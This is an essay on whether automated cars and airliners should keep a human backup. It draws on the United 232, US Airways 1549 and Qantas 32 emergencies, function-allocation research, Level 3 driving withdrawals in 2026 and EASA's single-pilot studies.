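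An off-duty United pilot in first class, who trained and examined DC-10 crews, offered to help. The captain invited him to the cockpit, sent him back to inspect the wings and then gave him the throttles. He worked them with one hand on each while the captain and first officer kept trying the flight controls. The flight engineer later went to look at the tail. The crew also contacted the airline's maintenance experts, who had no useful guidance.

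Controllers had planned for the aircraft to land on an 8,999-foot runway at Sioux City, but it ended up in line with a closed 6,600-foot runway. The captain accepted that runway because left turns were so difficult. The crew had to plan each change of thrust 20 to 40 seconds ahead. At the final approach speed of 215 knots, the aircraft covered 2.2 to 4.4 kilometres in that time. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose and right wing dropped, too late for the crew to correct with the engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

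The NTSB then had DC-10 captains, instructors and test pilots fly the damaged aircraft in a simulator. They could control speed, direction, rate of descent or touchdown point separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed the aircraft safely on a runway and that training would not have helped. It wrote that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

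The crew's skill turned a probable total loss into a crash that most people survived, but it could not make up for the missing controls. The FAA later required a change to the DC-10's hydraulic system, which was a better remedy than relying on the next crew to be as skilled or to have an instructor among the passengers.

### US Airways 1549: choosing the river

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese just after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 3,000 feet. The aircraft came down on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

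The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) shows how poorly the preparations fitted the event. Airbus had designed the checklist for double engine failure for use above 20,000 feet. In training, the failure began at 25,000 feet and the crew always managed to restart an engine. Pilots learned about water landings in the classroom, with a checklist designed for a plane with at least one working engine.

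The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, almost at once. This step was further down the checklist than the crew got. Starting the unit preserved electrical power and the normal flight controls, including protection against stalling. Meanwhile the first officer, who had just finished training, had the right checklist out before the captain asked for it.

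About a minute after the bird strike, the captain told controllers that the plane might end up in the Hudson. He later explained that turning back to LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options". He gave up the aircraft and any chance of a normal landing to keep the option most likely to save the people on board.

Investigators tested that choice in a simulator with pilots who knew exactly what would happen.

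| Attempted landing | Runs | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia runway 22, immediate turn | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia runway 13, immediate turn | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro runway 19, immediate turn | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia runway 13, turn after 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

The 35-second delay accounted for the time needed to recognise how much thrust the engines had lost and decide what to do. Judging the captain only by the immediate turns would assume he knew what to do before the birds struck. But a single delayed run is weak evidence. The immediate turns are better evidence for choosing the river, because even briefed pilots who lost no time failed in seven of 15 attempts. A failed attempt over Manhattan could also have killed people on the ground.

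The crew also made mistakes. The captain thought he was holding a safe speed, but the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots too slow in the last 200 feet, which contributed to a hard touchdown and a damaged fuselage. Ground proximity warnings had suppressed the low-speed warning. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because nothing in the cockpit showed that they were beyond restarting. The NTSB recommended technology to show pilots whether an engine can still produce thrust. It also wanted checklists to include instructions for leaving them early, such as skipping to the landing steps below a certain height.

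Equipment saved lives too. The NTSB (2010) said in a press release that many of the 64 people on the inflatable slides, which served as rafts, would probably have ended up in the water without them. Ferries reached the aircraft quickly. The successful water landing depended on two pilots, automatic stall protection that the captain had kept running, rafts, daylight and a busy river.

### Qantas 32: sorting the alerts

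On 4 November 2010, an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 burst at about 7,000 feet, four minutes after take-off from Singapore. *Uncontained Failure* (Lacagnina, 2013) reports that pieces of the engine went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. According to *A388, en-route Batam Island Indonesia, 2010*, the first alert was for an overheated turbine, and many alerts about other systems followed.

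Each alert came with its own procedure, and nobody had designed the procedures for this combination of damage. The crew spent about 50 minutes in a holding pattern working through them. They skipped steps that would have moved fuel between tanks because they could not be sure that the fuel system was intact. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later described asking which systems still worked instead of which had failed.

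The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) reports that the crew completed the required actions for a "multitude of system failures" and landed safely. Before the approach, they checked how the aircraft handled. Their first landing calculation gave no usable answer, so they revised the inputs and found that the aircraft should stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare.

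Five pilots were on board, as CAPA's *ATSB* also reports. Two were check captains, one assessing the captain and the other supervising the assessment. While two pilots flew and handled the alerts, the others could check their reasoning, look at the damage from the cabin and work on the landing figures.

The table sets out what each crew had to work with.

| | United 232 | US Airways 1549 | Qantas 32 |
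|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44 minutes | Three and a half minutes | More than an hour and a half |
| Skill | A captain with almost 30,000 hours, and an instructor | Practised basics; a recently trained first officer | Experienced captains and examiners |
| Information | Engine instruments; views of the wings and tail | A clear view of the river; no way to tell that the engines were ruined | Many alerts, some of doubtful value; views of the damage |
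| Control | Thrust from two engines | Normal flight controls, almost no thrust | Reduced but adequate controls and thrust |
| Spare people | One instructor | None | Three more pilots |

Time mattered most when the crew had to learn something. The United pilots needed many minutes to find out how their aircraft responded to thrust. The US Airways pilots had no time to learn a new way of flying, but their controls still worked normally, so they only had to choose where to go and how to get there. A driver with ten seconds is worse off than either crew. She can choose among actions she already knows, such as braking or swerving, but is unlikely to invent a new one.

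### What pilots do on ordinary flights

Famous rescues are too rare to show what people usually contribute. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 NASA study by Jon Holbrook, Michael Stewart and colleagues, notes that airlines and regulators collect a great deal of data on errors and failures, but hardly any on the actions that make routine flights go well. Analysts attribute up to 80 per cent of accidents at least partly to human error, and some people use that figure to argue for giving pilots a much smaller role. Holbrook and colleagues object that accidents are a small and unrepresentative sample of what pilots do.

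A US working group on flight-deck automation, drawn from the FAA and the aviation industry, reported in 2013 that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five, which would be 200,000 malfunctions per million flights. Commercial jets have had roughly one or two accidents per million departures in recent years, so crews manage something like 100,000 malfunctions for every accident of any kind.

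This figure shows that the automation in today's airliners works alongside pilots who often make up for faulty equipment, so nobody can assume that it would be equally safe without them. The figure does not mean that pilots prevent 100,000 accidents for each one that happens, because many malfunctions are minor, most have a written procedure, and software could handle some of them.

Resilience researchers study how systems cope with disturbances, and they look for four kinds of activity: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. A crew that takes extra fuel because storms are building up is anticipating. If the storms close the airport, the crew flies to another one and the passengers arrive late, but accident investigators don't hear about it because there was no accident.

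Such actions are hard to study because they leave few records when they succeed. A flight recorder may show that the aircraft slowed early, but not that the pilot had heard another crew report turbulence. Papers listed in the proceedings of ISAP (2021), an aviation psychology symposium, explore observations on ordinary flights and pilots' reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System as other sources. Both have biases. Pilots may behave differently with an observer in the cockpit, and they seldom report flights that seemed routine.

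Holbrook (2020) calls neglecting human contributions a largely unrecognised risk in decisions about safety and design. Those decisions now include how many pilots an airliner needs, which the FAA's *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (2023) addresses.

### Counting the failures too

Stories of rescue can also mislead. People remember the pilot who landed on the river, but they forget botched interventions or blame them on one person's incompetence. If someone takes over unnecessarily and causes a crash, commentators may call it human error and never count it against the policy of having a human backup. People also miss successful interventions that attract little attention, so nobody can tell from stories alone whether they make human intervention look better or worse than it is.

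The 80 per cent figure cannot show whether removing pilots would reduce accidents. Suppose a million flights produce five accidents, and pilots cause four of them, or 80 per cent. Suppose pilots also prevent ten others that the automation could not have prevented. Removing the pilots would avoid four accidents but add ten, raising the total from five to 11. If pilots prevented only two, the 80 per cent figure would be the same, but removing them would cut the total from five to three.

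An honest count would have to include five kinds of event:

- a person intervened when it was necessary, and it worked
- a person intervened when it was necessary, and it failed
- a person intervened unnecessarily, without harm
- a person intervened unnecessarily and made things worse
- a person should have intervened but did not.

Researchers would have to define these before looking at the outcomes, and search ordinary journeys as well as accidents. They would also need to estimate what the automation would have done if nobody had stepped in. For a self-driving car, they can replay the recorded scene in a simulator without the takeover, although other road users might have reacted differently to a car that kept driving itself. It is much harder to estimate what an airliner would have done without any pilots, because engineers designed it to have them.

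People who judge an intervention should see only what the operator could have known at the time. Otherwise they will tend to call a risky decision bold if it worked and reckless if it did not. The delayed run for flight 1549 was an attempt to be fair in this way.

### Is human variability an asset?

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that engineers treat variation in what people do as a defect, even though no complex system could work without it.

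"Work-as-imagined" is what designers and managers think people do, and "work-as-done" is what people actually do. The two always differ, because conditions keep changing and no designer can foresee them all. People close the gap by adjusting what they do. Stricter procedures and more automated machines are also based on work-as-imagined, so they can create new gaps for people to close.

In one example from operating theatres, a new monitoring system did not show anaesthetic teams the information they needed, so staff relabelled its channels and rearranged its display before each operation. They came to call this arrangement the "normal" screen, though they had to set it up again each time. The designers could easily have believed that their system worked well as delivered.

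Two of the flights described above fit the argument. The captain of flight 1549 started the power unit before the checklist called for it, and the Qantas crew declined to move the fuel. Following the procedures strictly would have been worse in the first case and possibly in the second.

But variation also includes the Uber operator watching television and the copilot of Air France 447 pulling back on the stick. In Landman and colleagues' experiment, surprise made pilots depart from the stall procedure, and they did worse. In the 2012 discussion at Volpe, the engineer Thomas Sheridan pointed out that most people act quickly in an emergency, while some wait and watch. A designer who cannot tell which kind of operator will be on duty has good reason to see this difference between people as a problem.

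After the event, it is too easy to call a departure from the rules an adaptation if it succeeded and an error if it failed. Hollnagel and Dekker want to keep variability "within acceptable limits" but offer no test for where those limits lie. Their evidence consists of examples, so it cannot show how often departing from a procedure helps.

Standard procedures can make improvisation easier. On flight 1549 each pilot knew his role without discussion, which left the captain free to look for a place to land. The defensible part of Dekker's argument is that people must be able to depart from the plan when it no longer fits. That ability is valuable when they understand the system and can see the effects of their actions. Random or distracted behaviour doesn't have this value, and rules can reduce it without stopping a skilled person from adapting.

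### What a design must preserve

If designers want to count on people in events that nobody foresaw, they have to preserve six things:

- **Time.** The automation should keep the vehicle stable, and alert the operator while there is still room to act.
- **Control.** At least one way of changing speed and direction must survive the failure, and it must work fast enough for the operator to correct mistakes.
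- **Information.** Operators need to know which systems still work and whether a repair is possible, as well as what has failed.
- **Skill.** They need regular practice in basic control and a sound understanding of how the system behaves.
- **Spare attention.** Somebody must be free to think about the problem while somebody or something else keeps the vehicle under control.
- **Authority.** Operators must be allowed to skip a step, change the order or abandon the original goal, and the equipment must let them do it.

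## Which tasks should stay with a person, and when is it safer to have no human backup?

A person should keep the tasks they do often enough to stay ready for, and the decisions they will have the time and information to make. Being on standby for a rare emergency meets neither condition. If a vehicle can reach a safe state by itself, its designers should not count on a person on standby, and it may be safer to leave that person out of the response. An airliner with a damaged wing can't stop and wait for help, so this reasoning doesn't justify removing its pilots.

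### Fitts's list and the leftovers

Function allocation means dividing work between people and machines. The best-known method lists what each does better. The American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up such a list in a 1951 report on air traffic control. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) reproduces it in full.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
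|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
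| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts was writing about the machines of 1951, and parts of his list are out of date. Computers now store far more than anyone can remember, and they recognise many patterns well. People have kept more of their advantage in improvising.

The list also treats each task separately. If a machine steers better than a person, the designer gives it the steering. The person must then watch the machine steer, a task that is not on the list and that people do badly. Fitts and his colleagues themselves warned against assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. Merat and Louw add that such lists leave out circumstances. A driver who is better than the automation in the morning may be worse after four hours on the road at night.

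*Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes two other traditional methods. In leftover allocation, the practice Bainbridge criticised, designers automate everything they can and give people the rest. In economic allocation, they automate a task only if that costs less than having a person do it. For example, a railway might keep a guard to close the doors because automatic checks would cost more than the guard's wages. Neither method requires designers to consider whether the remaining tasks form a job that someone can do well.

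### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed the four functions that Onnasch and colleagues later used in their meta-analysis: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can automate one function almost completely and leave another to the person.

Inagaki applies the scheme to TCAS, the system that helps airliners avoid mid-air collisions. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, calculates whether one is a threat and selects a climb or a descent. It automates gathering and analysing information almost completely, gives advice on the decision and leaves the action, flying the manoeuvre, to the pilots.

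Sheridan's ten-level scale describes how far to automate a decision or action. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person entirely. Inagaki and his colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the computer tells the person what it is about to do, then does it immediately. They intended this level for emergencies that leave no time for a veto but where an unexplained manoeuvre could confuse the operator.

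Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens suggested that designers choose a provisional level of automation for each function, then check how it affects the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of its mistakes would be. The researchers were most cautious about automating risky decisions, except where a person would have no time to decide.

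### A closed lane under two designs

Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h passes a sign 800 metres before a closed lane. It will reach the closure in 24 seconds. In an advisory design, the car helps a driver who is watching the road. In a standby design, the car handles the closure while the driver reads, and she takes over only on request.

| Function | Advisory design | Standby design |
|---|---|---|
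| Gathering information | Sensors and driver both look for signs, cones and other vehicles | Sensors do all of it |
| Analysing | The car works out which lane is closed and displays the gaps in the next one | The car works out the same things, but the driver isn't looking |
| Deciding | The car suggests a gap; the driver accepts it or chooses another | The car chooses the gap |
| Acting | The car changes lane once the driver approves | The car changes lane |

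BMW's new supervised motorway system already works much like the advisory design. According to DonanımHaber's *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*, the driver can approve a lane change just by looking in the right direction.

Both designs should cope with an ordinary closure, and the standby design may do better because an inattentive driver can miss the sign. The designs differ when the traffic leaves no gap. Suppose the standby car searches for one over the first 400 metres and then sends a takeover request. Braking firmly at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 185 metres to stop. That leaves 215 metres, or about six and a half seconds, before it has to start braking. A driver who looks up from a book can probably put her foot on the brake in that time, but she is unlikely to know how fast the cars in the next lane are approaching. If the car instead sent its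 request at the sign, she would have more than 18 seconds, but it would interrupt her at every set of roadworks, including those it could have handled.

Now suppose a road worker is waving traffic onto the hard shoulder, contrary to the signs. An attentive driver in the advisory car can see the worker and reject the suggested gap. The standby car may detect a problem and request help, or it may miss the problem and follow the signs. Merat and Louw describe a simulator study of such silent failures. Drivers took longer to regain control and left their lane more often when they had been doing a visual task on a low screen than when they only had to watch the road.

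### Shared steering

In haptic shared control, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the path the car has calculated while the driver keeps hold of the wheel. She can feel what the automation is doing and push against it. She doesn't have to take over suddenly because she never stops steering.

Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie tested driving assistance in 2005 with 11 people in a simulator. The assistance improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced how much participants needed to look at the road by 29 per cent. Needing to look less could be a benefit or a danger, because a driver might use the spare attention to check her mirrors or to read a message.

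Shared steering can also hinder the driver when the automation is wrong. If the automation hasn't detected a tyre in the lane, the motor resists her as she tries to steer round it. A stronger motor gives more help but is harder to overpower, so it may delay her when she is right.

In interviews collected by Kyriakidis and colleagues, Neville Stanton says he prefers what he calls background automation. The driver drives, and the automation steps in only if she brakes too hard, drifts out of her lane or is about to crash. Electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking work this way. The machine is better suited to standby than a person is, because it doesn't get bored after months without an emergency.

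### Returning control at intervals

In adaptive automation, the division of work changes during the journey. Inagaki distinguishes changes triggered by an event, such as an obstacle the driver hasn't responded to, from changes triggered by measurements of the operator's workload or performance.

In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether a period of manual work would make people better monitors. Participants in a flight simulation had to track a target and manage fuel while an automated system controlled the engine gauges, and they also had to detect failures of that system. They completed three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes, while in another group only those who had been monitoring poorly did. The gauges stayed automated throughout for the comparison groups.

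All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was handling the gauges again. A short period of manual control can therefore restore some of the attention lost during monitoring, at least for the rest of a laboratory session. The experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through months of uneventful driving.

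The steering of a car is also harder to return to a person than a set of gauges. In the experiment by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle, so each practice period would begin with poor control. Measurements of the driver can also trigger a return at a bad moment. In one of Inagaki's examples, a car detects from the force on the steering wheel that the driver has not steered for some time. It could return the task to wake him up, but he may have stopped steering because he is falling asleep.

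A planned return of control to the driver on a quiet, straight stretch would avoid the worst of this, if the car first checks that the driver is watching the road. Airline pilots can similarly fly by hand in good weather, with a colleague beside them.

### Suggestions that people can reject

When automation suggests an action and a person decides, the person may accept whatever appears on the screen. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder studied this in 2001 with 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches in icy conditions. One display showed where ice had formed, and another told the pilots what to do about it. Both displays reduced stalls when they were accurate, but pilots did worse with an inaccurate display than with none. The harm was greatest with the display that gave instructions, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

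When something unanticipated happens, showing people the situation is safer than giving them only an answer. For example, a car could show both the gap it has chosen and the vehicles it has detected, so the driver can see if it has missed a motorcycle.

People can come to depend on warnings too. Inagaki had 20 students drive with a simulated cruise control that could brake no harder than 2.5 metres per second squared. When the vehicle ahead braked much harder than that, an alert signalled them to brake themselves. The alert worked in seven trials in a row and then failed to appear. The students braked significantly late, because they had begun to wait for the alert instead of judging the other vehicle's behaviour.

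### Who has the last word?

Many researchers hold that a person should always have final authority over the automation. Inagaki thinks this depends on the operator and the time available. Pilots should respond within 5 seconds to an instruction from TCAS, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, which comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. A car's collision warning may leave an untrained driver only a few seconds in total.

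Even professionals can make the wrong choice. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over southern Germany. TCAS, which could instruct the crews but not fly the manoeuvre itself, told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The crew told to climb descended instead, as an air traffic controller had instructed. The aircraft collided and 71 people died.

An automatic ground-collision system for fighter aircraft has the authority to take control from the pilot. It warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot doesn't respond, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control. The US Air Force has fitted it to F-16s, and it has saved pilots who had lost consciousness. An unconscious pilot can't make a better decision than the system, so this is an easy case for giving the machine authority.

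Limits on what a conscious pilot can do are harder to justify. In the Airbus A320's normal control mode, the computers prevent the pilot from banking more steeply than 67 degrees, stalling the aircraft or loading it beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. On a Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but the pilot can still exceed it by using more force.

A hard limit lets a frightened pilot make a large control movement without first working out how large it can safely be. On flight 1549, for example, the captain could pull back fully without stalling. But it also prevents any manoeuvre its designers considered too dangerous, even if the alternative is worse. The Boeing 747 that fell towards the Pacific in 1985 came out of its dive at about 5 g, twice its design limit, and lost parts of its tail. Nobody can say whether 2.5 g would have been enough. Airbus-style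 limits would probably have stopped that aircraft from rolling so far in the first place, provided they were still working.

Automatic protections may not be working, because they depend on sensors. In 2014 two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze over Spain, and the computers wrongly calculated that the aircraft was about to stall. They pushed the nose down, and it lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent. He had to keep pulling back on the stick until the crew switched off one of the computers supplying the data. On Air France 447, bad airspeed data led the computers to turn off the stall protection when the copilot needed it.

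Limits that pilots can overrule let them do something no designer planned, but give less protection against a confused pilot's mistakes. Hard limits protect better against those mistakes but can fail when the sensors do. A reasonable compromise is a firm limit that pilots can remove in a simple, well-practised way. The A321's pilots could remove the limit, but they first had to work out which computer to switch off.

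Cars raise the reverse problem when a driver who may be unfit to drive wants to take over. Merat and Louw ask whether a car that is driving well should hand control to an impaired driver on request. They suggest giving people less authority the longer the automation has been in control. That could stop a drowsy driver from grabbing the wheel, but it would also obstruct a driver who has just seen a danger the car has missed. In both cases, it would be safer for the car to slow down when the driver asks for control, before handing over the steering.

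### The argument against a human backup

The case for removing the backup has six steps:

1. A safety calculation can count on a backup only if that person will nearly always respond correctly in the time available.
2. People who have nothing to do for long periods stop paying attention, even if they have promised not to.
3. Better automation makes emergencies rarer, so the backup gets less practice and has more reason to look away.
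4. Training, warnings and cameras that monitor attention don't solve this, because some emergencies allow only a few seconds.
5. The vehicle must therefore be able to reach a safe state without the person.
6. Once it can, requesting a takeover adds little safety and invites bad takeovers.

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, came to this view after lending automated cars to employees in 2012 for the motorway part of their commutes. The employees had to promise to watch the road at all times, and they knew a camera was recording them. One turned round at 65 mph to look on the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep. The company gave up on the commuter system and set out to build cars that needed no driver. Its 2014 prototype was designed to have no steering wheel or pedals.

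The employees were volunteers trying something new, so their behaviour can't show how often ordinary owners would do the same. But they had strong reasons to behave well, and what they did fits the laboratory evidence on inattention in people monitoring automation.

Step 4 is weaker at low speed. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared from 60 km/h in a traffic jam can stop in less than 50 metres, so it can often wait for its driver to respond and stop if she doesn't. UN rules already require Level 3 cars to stop automatically in that situation. A car that can do this reliably doesn't depend on its driver for safety in the way the argument assumes.

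Step 6 depends on how many accidents the backup prevents and causes. Suppose the automation meets N events in which it can't carry on as normal. It ends a share s of them safely by itself, and the person rescues a share c of the rest. The person then prevents

N × (1 − s) × c

accidents. Having a backup is safer only if this number is higher than the number of accidents that people cause by taking over badly or without need.

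With 10,000 events, s = 0.95 and c = 0.5, the person prevents 250 accidents. If engineers improve the automatic stop so that s = 0.999, and the person becomes less attentive so that c falls to 0.3, the person prevents three. If bad takeovers then caused four accidents, the human backup would cause more accidents than it prevented. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same person could be worth having in an early version of a car and not in a later one.

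The argument also proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It is a good reason for designers to leave the person out of the safety calculation, but they could do that and still keep the steering wheel for use after the car has stopped. Only step 6 supports removing the wheel, and it depends on evidence about bad takeovers that is much harder to collect.

### Automatic emergency landing

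Many small aircraft carry one pilot and passengers who can't fly, so there has never been a reliable human backup if the pilot collapses. Garmin, an American avionics company, built a system called Autoland for this situation, and the FAA first approved it in 2020.

A passenger can activate the system by pressing a button, or it activates itself when the pilot stops responding. It compares nearby airports by distance, weather, runway length and remaining fuel, and broadcasts an emergency message. It then flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can switch it off. The passenger needs no flying skill, and pressing the button by mistake does little harm.

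Autoland made its first landing in a real emergency in December 2025, near Denver. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air had lost cabin pressure, and the system had activated itself. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, neither of the two pilots on board was incapacitated, but they decided to leave the system in control because the situation was complex. Thin air can impair people's judgement without their noticing, so the pilots had good reason not to rely on theirs.

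Autoland is meant to land a working aircraft when its pilot can't fly it. On United 232, the pilots were capable but had almost no working controls, so they steered with the engines. A system designed to land a working aircraft could not have done that unless an engineer had thought of it beforehand.

### What is lost when the person goes

The main objection to removing the human backup is that it also removes the ability to improvise. Nobody had written a procedure for what the crews of United 232, flight 1549 and Qantas 32 had to do. A safety calculation that includes only known failures leaves out such rescues, so it will tend to underestimate how useful the person is.

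This objection is strongest where the vehicle can't stop and the crew has time to think. Pilots in cruise usually have time and altitude. A driver who has been asleep at 120 km/h doesn't have time to think, and most of what she could do in the first few seconds is brake, which the car can do itself. Trains have run without drivers for decades on segregated metro lines, where people and other vehicles rarely get onto the track.

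Stopping isn't always safe either. A car may stop in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance, as robotaxi failures in 2025 and 2026 have shown. Somebody then has to work out what to do, but they may have minutes to do it and don't have to be in the driver's seat.

Stanton accepts much of the argument against the idle driver but draws a different conclusion. He thinks automated cars are worthwhile only if drivers are free from driving, supervising and liability, and in 2015 he thought this was a long way off. Until then, he wanted research to concentrate on background automation, which combines the person's judgement with the machine's quick reactions. The driver still has to drive, so this approach doesn't help people who want to read on the way to work or who can't drive.

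### Carmakers and conditional automation in 2026

Conditional automation directly tests the dispute, because the driver may stop watching the road but must still respond to a request to take over. Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold it in Germany, and both withdrew it from their updated luxury models in 2026.

| Carmaker | System | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot, up to 95 km/h in Germany and about 64 km/h in the US | Dropped from the updated S-Class and EQS; a 130 km/h version is in development, with no date |
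| BMW | Personal Pilot L3, up to 60 km/h on motorways | Dropped from the updated 7 Series; may return if it can be profitable |
| Stellantis | AutoDrive | Shelved in 2025 |
| General Motors | Eyes-off motorway driving | Planned from 2028, beginning with the Cadillac Escalade IQ |

S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes the retreat from Level 3 to high costs, weak demand, slow regulation and the carmaker's liability while the system is driving. The German systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched themselves off. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Mercedes owners in the United States paid $2,500 a year for a system that worked only in clear daylight on certain motorways in California and Nevada.

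These reasons are mostly commercial, so the withdrawals don't prove that takeovers were unsafe. But FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* lists the handover among the technical obstacles, because the car has to keep driving safely for several seconds after it detects a problem. That requirement probably contributed to the commercial failure too. A car that must handle those seconds alone needs costly sensors and is easier to approve for slow traffic in good weather, where few people will pay much to use it.

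Reports differ on what Mercedes will do next. Perez writes in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company plans to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* also reports the plan for Level 4, but adds that the company's head of driver assistance said in June that it was not giving up on Level 3. Mercedes's technology chief spoke in October of a new version in the next few years. The company has evidently changed its priorities, but it hasn't clearly accepted the argument that Level 3 should never exist.

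EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (2026) reports that General Motors will later extend its planned eyes-off driving to petrol models but has set no schedule for doing so. La Opinión's *Cadillac estrenará la IA de GM y el Escalade IQ tendrá autonomía* (2026) quotes GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, as wanting any GM vehicle to be able to drive itself anywhere. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models for trials on set roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

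The UN rules for Level 3 now allow speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes, so regulation is less of an obstacle to higher speeds than it was. But S&P Global found that only a few countries, including Germany, had adopted these rules into national law.

For now, BMW and Mercedes are replacing Level 3 with supervised systems that work on many more roads. BMW's system allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h and should cost about €1,450 instead of €6,000, according to DonanımHaber. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech* that Mercedes will offer its system to selected Californian owners in December 2026 and across the United States in spring 2027. It can change lanes, make turns and respond to traffic lights.

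These systems depend on the person more than Level 3 did. The driver must notice every failure, including silent ones, at motorway speed or in a busy city, while having little to do because the car is so capable. The cars monitor her attention, which should at least keep her from looking away for long. The move to supervised driving has reduced the carmakers' liability and the price of the equipment, but it has not solved the inattention that led Google to stop relying on commuters to supervise its cars.

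### One pilot at the controls

Airlines face the same choice between a backup who is awake and one who is asleep. In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, to examine flying with fewer pilots, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Supporters point to lower costs, a shortage of pilots and how little usually happens in cruise.

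EASA studied two ways to fly with fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), two pilots are on board, but one flies alone during part of the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one pilot would fly from take-off to landing. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the cruise version for EASA, using interviews, a survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The resting pilot would be away for about two and a half hours, whereas at present a pilot can nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes.

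They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that it would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The main problems were:

- **Detecting incapacity.** In one simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Sensors are less accurate, especially if the pilot is confused but still conscious. Software that looks for illogical inputs won't help during a long cruise in which no inputs are necessary.
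- **Waking up.** Thinking can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep. In the experiments the woken pilot was supposed to take no part in decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this rule hard to follow.
- **Checking decisions.** A pilot flying alone during a medical emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot had returned and they had gone through the options together.

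The pilot flying also could not leave the seat to use the toilet, which healthy pilots need to do a little more than every two hours on average.

Some results were reassuring. Workload stayed comfortable during the solo period, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did normally, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. But crews said they found it hard to work as a team again. The experiments were small. Manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of the systems that would support the lone pilot, so the result could change with better technology.

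The conclusion is that proof of safety is missing, which doesn't establish that such flights would have more accidents. That is still a good reason to wait, because two-pilot flying is already very safe and anyone proposing to change it should have to show that the new arrangement would be as safe. The scheme would also weaken the crew in the situations where people contribute most. Qantas 32 had three extra pilots, whereas a lone pilot would have to handle the surprise, the flying and the radio while the only other pilot was still waking up.

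AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA accepted the need for more research and new cockpit technology. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that would monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload. Manufacturers would first have to prove its benefits with two pilots on board, and EASA will consider smaller crews only after that experience. This order makes sense because the pilots and the equipment can then catch each other's mistakes.

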